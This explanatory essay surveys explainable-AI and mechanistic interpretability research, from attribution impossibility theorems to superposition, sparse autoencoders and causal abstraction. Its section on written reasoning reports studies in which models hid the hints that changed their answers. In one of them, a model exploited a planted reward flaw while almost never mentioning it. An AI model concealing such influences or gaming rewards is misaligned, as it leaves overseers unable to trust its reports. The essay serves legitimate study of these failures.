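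*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) trains the model itself so that different explanation methods agree. This spares engineers some confusion, and the paper presents explanations only as one signal among several for checking a model. But agreement doesn't make the explanations faithful to the model. Two methods that both leave out an interaction between income and debt will agree with each other, as integrated gradients and Shapley values do for AND and OR.

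### What feature scores can't tell us

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a more general limit on SHAP, integrated gradients and similar methods. Their theorem covers every method that is both *complete* and *linear*. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline. It is linear if, when the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, it scores each feature using only that feature's function.

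The theorem also assumes that the baseline includes some values outside the neighbourhood we are asking about. A single distant training example is enough. The second assumption is that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour inside the neighbourhood with straight-line segments outside it. Networks of reasonable size that use max(0, z) meet this condition, but linear models don't.

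Now suppose someone wants to use a feature's score to decide between two hypotheses about how the model behaves near an input, for example that its output rises with income or that it falls. Call the rates at which she correctly recognises each of them, in the worst case, the sensitivity and the specificity of her test. The theorem states that

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

Someone who ignores the score and tosses a coin reaches exactly 1.

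Suppose two models assess an applicant using only her income, which is €30,000, and the baseline is €50,000. Model A's output rises steadily from 0.40 at her income to 0.60 at the baseline. Model B's output is the same at those two incomes, but it falls to 0.35 at €35,000 before rising. A complete attribution method must give income a score equal to the difference between the applicant's output and the baseline output, which is 0.40 − 0.60 = −0.20 for both models. Yet earning €2,000 more would help her under model A and hurt her under model B. Bilodeau and colleagues show that the same construction works for any score and any local behaviour, so even a score of zero or a very large score doesn't establish whether a small change in the feature would affect the output.

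This is a worst-case result, and real training may rarely produce models like B, so Bilodeau and colleagues ran experiments on five tabular data sets and three image data sets. They trained ten networks for each and tested whether explanation methods could tell if increasing a single feature would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to that feature at all. They found the right answers by changing the feature and running the network again. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tables, but no method did well on images. The image test was harsh because it treated each pixel as a separate feature, while people who look at a saliency map usually care about whole regions.

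Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question first and then running the model many times to answer it, as the bank clerk in an earlier section did with an applicant's income. This can take a lot of computation. They estimate that about 20,000 runs would detect a model's sensitivity to a watermark of ten pixels more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms, provided the output can't change faster than the input. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that might act together.

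*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) adds to these limits. It claims that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete. The proof assumes only that several models predict about equally well, as in a Rashomon set, and software has checked each step. Suppose the lender's model relies only on the tax return, and after retraining it relies only on the bank statements. Its predictions barely change, but a faithful ranking of the two features must change. A ranking that stays the same either is wrong about one of the two models or leaves the features tied.

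*The Attribution Impossibility* also describes the compromises that remain possible, some of which use an ensemble of models. An ensemble could suit a scientist who wants to know which features are generally useful for prediction, but it is less helpful to an applicant whose refusal came from one model.

### Must a simplified explanation be wrong?

Rudin has a more basic objection to post-hoc explanations. If an explanation agreed with the model in every case, we could use it in place of the model. An explanation that is simpler than the model must therefore differ from it somewhere, and in those cases it misstates what the model does. For example, someone who has only the decision tree from the previous section cannot tell which applicants the bank's network would treat differently. Ribeiro and colleagues partly concede the point, writing that complete faithfulness is often impossible without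 a complete description of the model, and ask only that the explanation be accurate near one input.

The objection applies best to surrogates, which are supposed to imitate the model. A counterfactual can be true even though it leaves out almost everything about the model. For example, "You would have got the loan with an income of €35,000" can be correct even if nobody could reconstruct the model from it.

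Fleisher (2022) defends surrogates in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, arguing that an explanation of a model can serve as an idealisation, like the ideal gas law. It may help people understand the model even if it isn't perfectly accurate and doesn't follow a similar procedure. Sullivan (2024) takes a similar view in *SIDEs* and tries to distinguish idealisations from deceptive explanations.

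LIME's surrogates for AND and OR show how this could work. Here are their outputs when we let weights halve with each input we switch off, next to those of the explanation that Shapley values provide:

| Inputs on | AND | LIME for AND | OR | LIME for OR | Shapley for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −0.44 | 0 | 0.44 | 0 |
| One | 0 | 0.22 | 1 | 0.78 | 0.5 |
| Both | 1 | 0.89 | 1 | 1.11 | 1 |

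An explanation can be inaccurate and still be useful. LIME's numbers are wrong in every row, but rounding them to the nearest whole number gives the right decision in every case, so the applicant could use them to work out whether solving one problem is enough. The Shapley explanation is exactly right for her actual situation and for someone with neither problem, but she couldn't use it to work that out.

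Fleisher's reply doesn't justify every post-hoc method. As with the gas law, someone who offers a surrogate as an idealisation needs evidence that what it leaves out makes little difference to the user's question, and some indication of where it stops working. The user also has to know that it is a simplification. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest part of this, since LIME can estimate and report how well the surrogate matches the model on the altered copies. Without such an estimate, a user looking at a bar chart of feature scores can't tell a good idealisation from a bad one. If a map looks the same after we replace the network's weights with random numbers, it isn't an idealisation of that network.

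### The reasoning that language models write down

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer. People tend to read this text as an explanation of the answer, and it is easier to follow than a list of feature scores. Unlike the explanations other methods produce, it can also affect the answer, because the model generates each word partly from the words before it, including its own. But training a model to write helpful text and give correct answers doesn't guarantee that the text mentions everything that influenced the answer.

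Researchers can't compare the text with a known list of the model's real reasons, so they test it by intervention. One method is to cut the reasoning short or insert a mistake, and see whether the answer changes. If it doesn't, the model probably didn't need that part of the text. Another is to add a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a remark that an expert favours option C. If the model answers B without the hint and C with it, the hint very likely made the difference. The researchers then check whether the written reasoning mentions it:

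faithfulness rate = answers switched to the hinted option where the text admits using the hint ÷ all answers switched to the hinted option

In 2025, Chen, Benton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic used this method in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. Across six kinds of hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet revealed that it had used the hint 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. In most cases, the text gave reasons for the answer but left out the hint that had changed it. The researchers also trained a model on tasks where it could get a high score by exploiting a planted flaw. The model learned to exploit the flaw on more than 99% of the prompts, but in five of the six settings it mentioned the flaw less than 2% of the time.

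These rates may not apply to other kinds of reasoning. A model can follow a simple hint without writing anything down, but it may be unable to do a long calculation without writing out intermediate steps. Later in 2025, the research organisation METR repeated the experiment with hints that were hard to decode, and found that the models almost always wrote out the decoding. The written reasoning seems more reliable as a record of the steps a model needed than as a complete list of what influenced its answer. However, a model asked afterwards how it added two numbers may describe the method taught in schools when it internally used a different one.

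The 2025 figures describe models that have since been replaced, so they are poor estimates of how often a model of late 2026 leaves out an influence. What newer models report still needs to be checked, and a 2026 survey by Barez and colleagues, which lists models that interpret themselves among six main directions of research, includes procedures for validating such reports.

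## How are mechanisms inside a network found, and what has been found?

Mechanistic interpretability research explains a network's behaviour by identifying its internal parts and how they affect one another. Researchers look for features (here, patterns of activity inside the network that represent some property of the input) and circuits (sets of connected parts that together perform an identifiable computation). They have worked out almost completely how a few small networks operate. In large language models, they have traced some individual behaviours, and they disagree about how much more can be worked out.

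Much of this work concerns transformers, the networks behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Attention layers alternate with MLP layers. Attention layers move information from one token's position to another's, while MLP layers are ordinary hidden layers like the one in the XOR network. The units in the MLP layers are called the model's "neurons".

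### From watching to intervening

The simplest method is to record a unit's activation on many inputs and look at which inputs activate it most. Barez and colleagues describe some early successes. In 2014, researchers found that the early layers of an image classifier responded to edges and deeper layers to more complex patterns. Others soon found units in language networks that tracked quotation marks, brackets and line lengths.

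But a unit can track brackets without affecting the network's output. To test whether it matters, researchers disable it, usually by fixing its activation at zero or at its average, and see what changes. This is called ablation, and switching off h2 in the two XOR networks was a small example. In a large network, ablation may produce a state that no real input would produce, or other units may make up for the loss. A behavior can also depend on a part that has no specific role in it, as Donkey Kong did in Jonas and Kording's study of a microprocessor.

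Activation patching replaces an activation with a realistic one instead of deleting it. Suppose a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". A researcher runs the first prompt and stores the activations. Then she runs the second prompt, but gives one unit its stored value. She measures the model's score for "Paris" minus its score for "Rome", which is 4 on the first prompt, −4 on the second, and 2 after the swap. The swap has restored

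(2 − (−4)) / (4 − (−4)) = 75%

of the difference, so this unit carries much of the information that separates the prompts. She still doesn't know whether it stands for the tower, the city or the country, and needs more pairs of prompts to find out. By repeating such swaps for other units and for the connections between them, researchers can narrow a network down to the circuit behind one behaviour.

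### A clock with 113 hours

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered a small transformer that had learned to add two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. For example, 100 + 50 gives 37. The network was trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got all the training pairs right but did badly on the rest, which it began to get right thousands of training steps later. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

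The task is equivalent to adding hours on a clock with 113 hours, and a 12-hour clock illustrates the network's method. Each hour sits at an angle of 30° times its number, so adding five hours turns the hand by 150°. From 9 o'clock, at 270°, the hand moves to 420°, which is the same position as 60°, or 2 o'clock, so the rotation also gives the remainder when 14 is divided by 12.

A network has no hand to turn, but it can work with the cosine and sine of the hand's angle. Two formulas from trigonometry give the cosine and sine of a sum:

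cos(A + B) = cos A·cos B − sin A·sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A·cos B + cos A·sin B

The cosine and sine are 0 and −1 for 9 o'clock, and −0.87 and 0.5 for 5 o'clock. The formulas give 0·(−0.87) − (−1)·0.5 = 0.5 and (−1)·(−0.87) + 0·0.5 = 0.87, which are the cosine and sine of 60°.

To read off the answer, the network gives every candidate c, at angle C, the score cos(A + B − C), which is highest when c is correct. The trouble is that the neighbouring hours do almost as well. They score 0.87 on a 12-hour clock, and on a 113-hour clock they would score 0.998. A second clock, whose hand moves 150° per hour instead of 30°, helps to separate them:

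| Hours from the right answer | 30° clock | 150° clock | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 5 | −0.87 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 6 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

The right answer now leads by 1 instead of 0.13. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five clocks, whose hands moved 14/113, 35/113, 41/113, 42/113 and 52/113 of a full turn per hour. An answer that is too high by 8 scores 0.998 out of 1 on the first clock, but only about 1.4 out of 5 across all five if they count equally.

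The evidence for this account comes from every stage of the computation. The weights that turn each number into activations consist almost entirely of sines and cosines at a few frequencies. For 433 of the 512 hidden units, sines, cosines and their products at a single frequency explain more than 85% of the variation in activation. The five cosines explain 95% of the variation in the output scores. Nanda and colleagues also found that removing any of the five frequencies from the output made the network perform worse, while removing all the others together made it perform better. That would be hard to explain if the clocks were only a by-product of some other method.

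The account also explains part of the grokking. Nanda and colleagues removed the five frequencies at different points in training and found that the clocks had formed gradually, well before the network did well on new pairs. The late improvement came as training, which penalised large weights, removed the memorised answers.

This network was unusually easy to study because it had one layer, its task had an exact mathematical description, and the researchers recognised the trigonometry it used. Not all networks trained on this task use the same procedure.

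### Measuring an explanation by the length of a proof

Gross and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, proposed measuring how much such an explanation contributes by using it to prove a claim about the model's accuracy and seeing how much shorter the proof becomes.

Researchers trained small transformers to output the largest number in a list. With four numbers from 0 to 63, there are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible lists. Someone can prove how accurate a model is without knowing how it works by running it on every list.

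The model attends more to larger numbers, then copies the number it attends to. Someone who knows this can write a much shorter proof. She can check from the weights that attention rises with the size of the number and that copying works for each of the 64 numbers, then calculate how much the smaller numbers could interfere in the worst case. One such calculation covers a great many lists. However, the proof usually guarantees a lower accuracy than the model has, because it treats the worst case as if it always happened.

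An explanation therefore contributes more if it shortens the proof without weakening the guarantee much. Gross and colleagues compared 102 ways of constructing proofs on 151 trained models. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and explanations that were more faithful to the model gave stronger guarantees. An explanation that is merely plausible is thus unlikely to do well on this measure. For example, if the model didn't attend to the largest number, a short proof that assumed it did would guarantee almost nothing.

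The approach works badly when the weights contain many small irregularities that no explanation covers. A proof has to assume that they all have the worst possible effect, and these worst-case errors add up from one step to the next. Gross and colleagues consider this the main obstacle to using the method, and it gets worse in networks with more layers. A proof of accuracy also requires a definition of the right answer, which exists for finding the largest of four numbers but not for translating a letter well.

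### Why researchers stopped trusting neurons

In 2020, researchers described a neuron in InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, that responded both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. A neuron that responds to seemingly unrelated things is called polysemantic. If most neurons are polysemantic, listing what activates each one won't reveal much about how the network works.

The leading explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature across many neurons. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* explains why a network might do this. If each neuron represented one concept, a network of 1,000 neurons could represent at most 1,000 concepts, which seems far too few.

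Two neurons can store five features, A to E, if the features are rarely present together. Treat the two activations as coordinates on a sheet of paper, and give each feature an arrow of length 1, with 72° between neighbours. When several features are present, their arrows add up. To read out a feature, multiply the activations by the coordinates of its arrow, add the products, subtract 0.31, and replace negative results with 0. This gives:

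| Features present | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A and C | 0 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only A is present, the network identifies it correctly. When A and C are both present, it detects neither and outputs B, which lies between them. This arrangement is worthwhile if A and C almost never occur together. It also makes the neurons hard to interpret, because each responds to at least four of the five features.

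Anthropic researchers showed in 2022 that small networks learn arrangements like this by themselves when features are rare. Training can therefore produce superposition, but the evidence that it does so in large models was less direct. *Anthropic's SoLU softmax linear unit* describes an activation function that raised the share of readable neurons in a language model to 60%, though it may have hidden other features more deeply, and calls this moderate evidence for superposition. Chris Olah, a leading figure in interpretability, wrote in the Transformer Circuits Thread that he had once considered superposition the field's most important open problem.

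Polysemantic neurons alone don't prove the superposition hypothesis. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives three other ways they can arise. In the simplest, two neurons store two features, but the features' directions are at 45° to the neurons' axes. Both neurons therefore respond to both features, even though the network has enough neurons to give each feature its own.

### Sparse autoencoders

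If superposition is common, researchers need to recover the arrows from the activations. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to do this. It takes a list of activations x, converts it into a much longer list of feature strengths f, and tries to reconstruct x from f:

f = max(0, W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂f + b₂

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ·Σ fᵢ

The first part of the loss penalises reconstruction errors. The second penalises feature strengths, so that only a few are above zero for any one input. λ sets the balance between the two. Each column of W₂ is the arrow for one feature. People or language models then try to describe a feature by looking at the inputs that activate it.

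In 2023, Anthropic researchers broke down a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, which were much easier to describe than the neurons. A year later, they extracted millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. When they increased that feature's activation, the model kept bringing up the bridge, which is good evidence that the feature affects what the model writes.

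The reconstructions leave out a lot, however. According to *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (Bushnaq, 2024), replacing one layer's real activations with an autoencoder's reconstruction usually makes a language model's predictions as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. The researcher Leo Gao basically agreed, and Nanda replied that the comparison is hard to calculate but seemed true to him. Autoencoders also have a version of the problem with saliency maps, because the usual summary scores often can't distinguish features that a model has learned from ones that an autoencoder finds in a transformer with random weights.

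### How Claude adds 36 and 59

A list of features doesn't show how the model gets from one to the next. In March 2025, Anthropic researchers published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, which uses attribution graphs to trace these steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They constructed a graph as follows:

1. Train a relative of the sparse autoencoder that imitates what the MLP layers do to their inputs, using features that people can try to describe.
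2. Run a prompt through this replacement, keep the attention patterns from the original model, and add a correction wherever the two differ.
3. Calculate how much each active feature adds to each later one. A feature with strength 2 and a connection of 0.5 adds 1.
4. Remove the features that matter little, and group similar ones together.
5. Change some of the remaining features in the original model and see whether its output changes as the graph predicts.

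For a prompt asking for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the graph had a step from Dallas to Texas and another from Texas to Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

For 36 + 59, the graph showed two routes to the answer. One estimated the sum at around 92. The other used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to get the sum's last digit, 5. Together, these results give 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5. But when the researchers asked the model how it had reached 95, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens.

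That is the method taught in schools, and the graph contained no sign of it. The model probably learned to describe addition from explanations that people had written, but had to develop its own way to add. Although its account correctly explains why 36 + 59 is 95, it is false as a description of how the model got the answer. A study of such mismatches would need to start with verbalizable representations, those a model can put into words, which are the subject of a July 2026 paper by Gurnee and colleagues.

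The Anthropic researchers reported that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, they found only a small part of the mechanism. The method takes the attention patterns as given, so it can't explain why the model attended to one word instead of another. The corrections in step 2 are also unexplained, and a graph can miss any computation that passes through them. The published cases therefore show what the method can find when it works well, and they aren't a representative sample of how the model usually works.

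### Were the neurons readable all along?

Nick Cammarata, who helped describe the cat-and-car neuron in 2020, now works at Goodfire, which develops interpretability tools. His October 2026 essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that he and most of the field misread the evidence for superposition. He now thinks the neuron detects V shapes. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that other things also activate it, including the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, and that round shapes inhibit it. Cammarata apparently revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron does still detect cats and cars, which have the V shape in common.

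Someone who looks for a common element in what activates a neuron can nearly always find one, so a new label means little by itself. This label is more useful because it also predicts which animals and objects the neuron won't respond to. According to the Hindustan Times, the neuron responds to foxes' faces but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

Cammarata also reinterprets a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. He and Olah had taken this for superposition, but he now points out that no later neuron reads the combination back out. To his knowledge, nobody has published a second circuit of the right kind. He attributes the confusing neurons in InceptionV1's last layer to faults in its architecture. When he trained a version with ordinary improvements, on the same data and at the same size, he judged 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy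 to interpret. Even if its neurons are readable, the layer could still contain hidden features.

He proposes "recursive generalization" as an alternative to superposition, in which a neuron starts with one meaning and gains related ones during training. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". If we looked only at the finished neuron, we might think training had combined these at random.

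The essay's best-known figures concern language models. In 2023, when Cammarata worked at OpenAI, he and his colleagues could interpret about 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. He now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. For Qwen3-32B, a newer model, he gives figures for neuron poles. The activation of a neuron in such a model can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive, and each sign is one pole:

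| Poles in Qwen3-32B | Estimated share |
|---|---|
| One main job, often with small related offshoots | roughly 90% |
| Two related jobs | about 7% |
| Not yet understood | 2–4% |

The share of whole neurons with one job at each pole would be lower, about 81% if the exceptions fall on poles independently.

What counts as one meaning affects the new figures much more than sampling error, which is about four percentage points either way with 500 neurons. The 2023 project measured how well an automatically written description predicted a neuron's activations, whereas the new figures depend on a judgement about whether a neuron's activations belong together. The blogger thezvi points out in *I Can See Everything* that the increase from 1.7% to 90% is not a like-for-like comparison. It also compares two different models. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and the audit preliminary,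 and says the exact share depends on where one draws the line, especially for weak activations.

Nanda, who now leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thinks the essay's definition of a neuron with a single meaning is too loose, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*. He also told reporters that it will be hard to guarantee a complete picture of what a neuron does. The Hindustan Times gives the example of a neuron for pointed objects that might also contribute to a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. Even if every neuron had one obvious meaning, knowing those meanings wouldn't tell us what the neurons do in combination.

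### The technical paper and the first outside test

The technical paper that Cammarata had promised came out on 10 November 2026. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied one model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that a router sends each token to a few of many small sub-networks. They report three main results:

- **Few neurons matter at once.** Switching off the weakest 92.2% of activations in the experts raised the model's loss by only 2.9%.
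- **Most neurons have one important role.** Tigges and colleagues traced what drives each neuron and what uses its output. Most had a single role, or one that mattered far more than the others, though some were "genuinely polysemantic".
- **Short descriptions predict activity.** AI agents ran experiments on neurons and described them in words. A second model used the descriptions to tell text that activates a neuron from random text, with 95% accuracy. When it used them to simulate strong activations, this repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron.

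The third result is the closest to the tests of understanding discussed earlier, since it involves making predictions and checking them. But the 95% is less impressive than it looks, because a judge who knows only that a neuron responds to Colorado should have little trouble telling a passage about Denver from a random one. The simulation is a harder test, but it covers only strong activations.

A 2.9% rise in loss may also be more serious than it sounds, for the reason Bushnaq gave. If loss falls with the twentieth root of computing power, roughly as early studies of scaling found, such a rise cancels the benefit of a little over 40% of the computing power used in training. This setback is still much smaller than the one Bushnaq estimated for autoencoders, although he studied other models and a different kind of change.

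In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026), an apparently unidentified group, repeated the first test on 23 open models, counting how many neurons each model needed per token with the same 2.9% rise in loss allowed. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The group also found that the model Goodfire tested keeps about 18% of its active neurons, not 7.8%, when the count includes a part that Tigges and colleagues had left untouched.

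This post has not been reviewed, and it measures how many neurons a model uses, not whether they have clear meanings. The team has announced a test of the 90% claim but not published it, so the claim still has no independent replication. The count of 286,000 suggests that readable neurons wouldn't give us a readable model, because nobody could read that many descriptions for each token.

Most questions about a model don't require studying all its neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that about 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model made its verbs agree with their subjects. They also found small sets of neurons that a model used to get from a city to its state, and could change the answer by adjusting them. By their measurements, circuits of neurons are as sparse as circuits of autoencoder features. This supports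 the more modest part of Cammarata's argument, that researchers can often study a network directly without training a second one to untangle it. It doesn't settle whether superposition occurs, because a network could store some features in single neurons and spread others across many.

### Is the whole programme misguided?

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott had criticized the wider programme in May 2025, in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*. They argue that a large model is a complex system, like the weather or a brain, and that we shouldn't expect to compress terabytes of weights into an explanation short enough for a person to follow. This is close to Lillicrap and Kording's argument about Go.

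Hendrycks and Hiscott also point to a poor record after years of effort. DeepMind researchers spent months studying how the language model Chinchilla picks the right letter in a multiple-choice question. Their explanation held only in part when the researchers replaced A, B, C and D with other letters. Hendrycks and Hiscott would prefer to work from the top down, by finding and controlling patterns spread across many units without first explaining the individual units.

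Defenders of interpretability reply that the record is better than this. Goodfire's *On optimism for interpretability*, published in July 2025, points to circuits that researchers have found and to meaningful structure in the activations of image and language models. Goodfire has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but the modular-addition network and the Dallas graph are real examples. Neither is enough to rebut the argument from compression, because the network is tiny and the graph concerns one kind of question. They do show that a short explanation of a particular behaviour can be correct even if no short explanation of the whole model exists.

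Google DeepMind's interpretability team has adopted more modest aims. In March 2025, it reported that sparse autoencoders did worse than simple classifiers trained on the model's activations at detecting harmful requests in unfamiliar conditions, and it gave work on the autoencoders lower priority. In July, Nanda told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that he had gone from seeing interpretability as a "low chance of incredibly big deal" to a "high chance of medium big deal". He later explained in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that his team had given up on full reverse-engineering as its goal. The team now judges a method by whether it helps with tasks that stand in for safety problems and can be tested on current models.

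Cammarata draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the size of modern models. In his view, neurons in larger models are narrower and easier to recognise, and each neuron that researchers explain limits what its neighbours could be doing, as in a crossword. Understanding a whole network might then be easier than understanding only the part that produces, say, deception, because nobody knows in advance which neurons that part includes. He calls the idea that this might be most of what interpretability needs "highly speculative".

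## Does a network have one correct explanation?

Cammarata's comparison with a crossword assumes that the puzzle has only one solution. People doubt this for two reasons, which are easy to confuse. Different networks can produce the same behaviour in different ways, and a single network may have several explanations that all pass the available tests.

The two XOR networks from the opening section give the same four answers, but one counts the inputs that are on, while the other compares the two inputs. Switching off a hidden unit shows which network we have, so this case doesn't imply that either network has more than one correct explanation.

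In the network that compares its inputs, hidden unit h1 is 1 when only the first input is on, h2 is 1 when only the second is on, and the output is h1 + h2. This last step could be an "or" or an "exclusive or", which differ only when both hidden units are active. That never happens with inputs of 0 and 1, but a researcher can make it happen by turning on only the second input and setting h1 to the value it has when only the first is on. The output is then 2, so the last step is an "or" if she reads every output above 0.5 as "yes", and an "exclusive or" if she reads only outputs near 1 as "yes". The experiment doesn't determine which reading she should use.

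### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted how many explanations of this kind one network can have. They trained a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three units each and one output to compute XOR, and searched it in two ways:

- **Starting from the network.** They ran every possible circuit on its own, with the rest of the network removed, and found 85 that got every answer right. For each circuit, they then looked for ways to label every unit with a logic gate, such as "and", that fitted its activations. There were about 536 labellings per circuit on average, or 45,543 in total.
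- **Starting from an algorithm.** They took two ways of building XOR from simpler gates and looked for groups of units that behaved like those gates. They tested each group with activation patching, by checking whether the swap changed the output as the algorithm predicted. The share of correct predictions is the interchange intervention accuracy. They found 159 placements with a perfect score, including some for each algorithm.

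The number of explanations grew quickly with the size of the network. With two units in each hidden layer, the search that started from the network found a median of 38 explanations, and the search that started from an algorithm found a median of 8. With five units, the medians were 910,000 and 3,700. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the numbers, but only up to four gates. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone.

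These counts probably exaggerate the problem. XOR has only four cases, so it is an easy test to pass. Méloux and colleagues also treat two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different units. But a network may contain redundant parts, so two circuits could each do the job and neither explanation would be wrong. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to also account for the parts it leaves out. They don't think preferring the simplest explanation would be enough, since it seems arbitrary to reject a quite different account because it has one more unit.

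### Matching an algorithm to a network

The swapping test comes from a theory called causal abstraction, which specifies when a network carries out an algorithm. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, explain it with a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The subject sees two pairs of objects and has to say whether the relation within each pair, "same" or "different", is also the relation within the other. A natural algorithm has three steps:

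1. B1 records whether the first two objects are the same.
2. B2 records whether the last two are the same.
3. The answer is "yes" if B1 and B2 agree.

Geiger and colleagues describe a small network, built by hand, whose first layer contains two copies of h1 and h2, one for each pair. If two objects differ, one of their units is active, and if they are the same, both units are 0. So B1 corresponds to whether the first pair's units are equal. Suppose the inputs are 1, 0 and 1, 1. The first pair differs and the second doesn't, so the answer is "no". If we now set the first pair's units to 0, as they would be for two identical objects, the algorithm predicts that the answer will change to "yes". The network has to agree with the algorithm about this and every other such change:

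τ(Run(L, i)) = Run(H, ω(i))

Here L is the network, H is the algorithm, and i is a change to the network. The function ω gives the matching change to the algorithm, and τ translates the network's state into the algorithm's. Changing the network and then translating its state must give the same result as making the matching change in the algorithm.

Training rarely produces such a tidy arrangement. Geiger and others had earlier failed to match this algorithm to groups of units in a trained network. They succeeded after rotating a layer's activations, which means measuring them along new directions instead of one unit at a time. Rotations are linear, and most work of this kind allows only linear mappings, although the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require linearity.

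### When every algorithm fits

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without this restriction, the theory becomes almost empty. Any algorithm that gives the right answers can then be matched perfectly to any network that meets five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed, as texts and digital images can.
- Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer, so no layer loses information.
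- In every layer, some pattern of activation leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough units and layers to fit the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

The second assumption best explains why the theorem holds. If a layer's activations identify the input, a complicated enough mapping can recover that input, calculate what the algorithm would do with it, and choose activations that lead the later layers to the required output. The mapping then does the computing that researchers attribute to the network. Hilary Putnam and John Searle had raised a similar objection to theories of when a physical object runs a program. They argued that if we can match the object's states to the program's however we like, far too many objects would count as running far too many programs.

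Sutter and colleagues also trained such mappings. One task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with the right name. They tried to match a simple algorithm, which checks the order of the names, to language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The match was almost perfect even for models with random weights, which can't do the task. The theorem doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that the network succeeds at the task. With linear mappings, the match improved roughly as the model did, and came close to perfect only in the fully trained model.

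One remedy is to allow only linear mappings, which helps only if networks store the relevant information linearly. Small recurrent networks that repeat sequences of symbols have developed non-linear representations, though Geiger and colleagues know of no example in which a large pretrained language model represents a variable of an algorithm non-linearly. When researchers have no reason to expect linearity, Sutter and colleagues suggest checking how much accuracy they gain from a more complicated mapping. They also recommend testing the mapping on new cases. Their own complicated mapping failed on test sentences containing names that hadn't appeared in the training sentences.

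Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem but deny that it makes explanations worthless. They argue that an algorithm may be a poor explanation of a network that technically implements it, because we usually want to know what the network will do in new situations. If a child compares shapes and faces by the three steps above, we can expect her to compare arrows too, provided she can tell up from down. They cite evidence that similar predictions are possible for language models, where finding a model's internal variables with linear mappings helped researchers predict how it would handle new versions of a task, such as prices in Turkish lira instead of dollars. This standard is close to the prediction test of understanding from an earlier section. It would rule out the mapping that failed on new names, but two explanations could still predict equally well.

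### Recognising the same mechanism twice

Researchers may be able to tell that two networks work the same way without first explaining either. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, make variants of each network by altering parts that don't matter for the task, so each variant should work the same way as its original. If networks A and B also work the same way, B's activations should resemble those of A's variants about as closely as A's do, and A should be the closer match only about half the time. Their measure, congruity, is 1 in that case and 0 if each network is always closer to its own variants.

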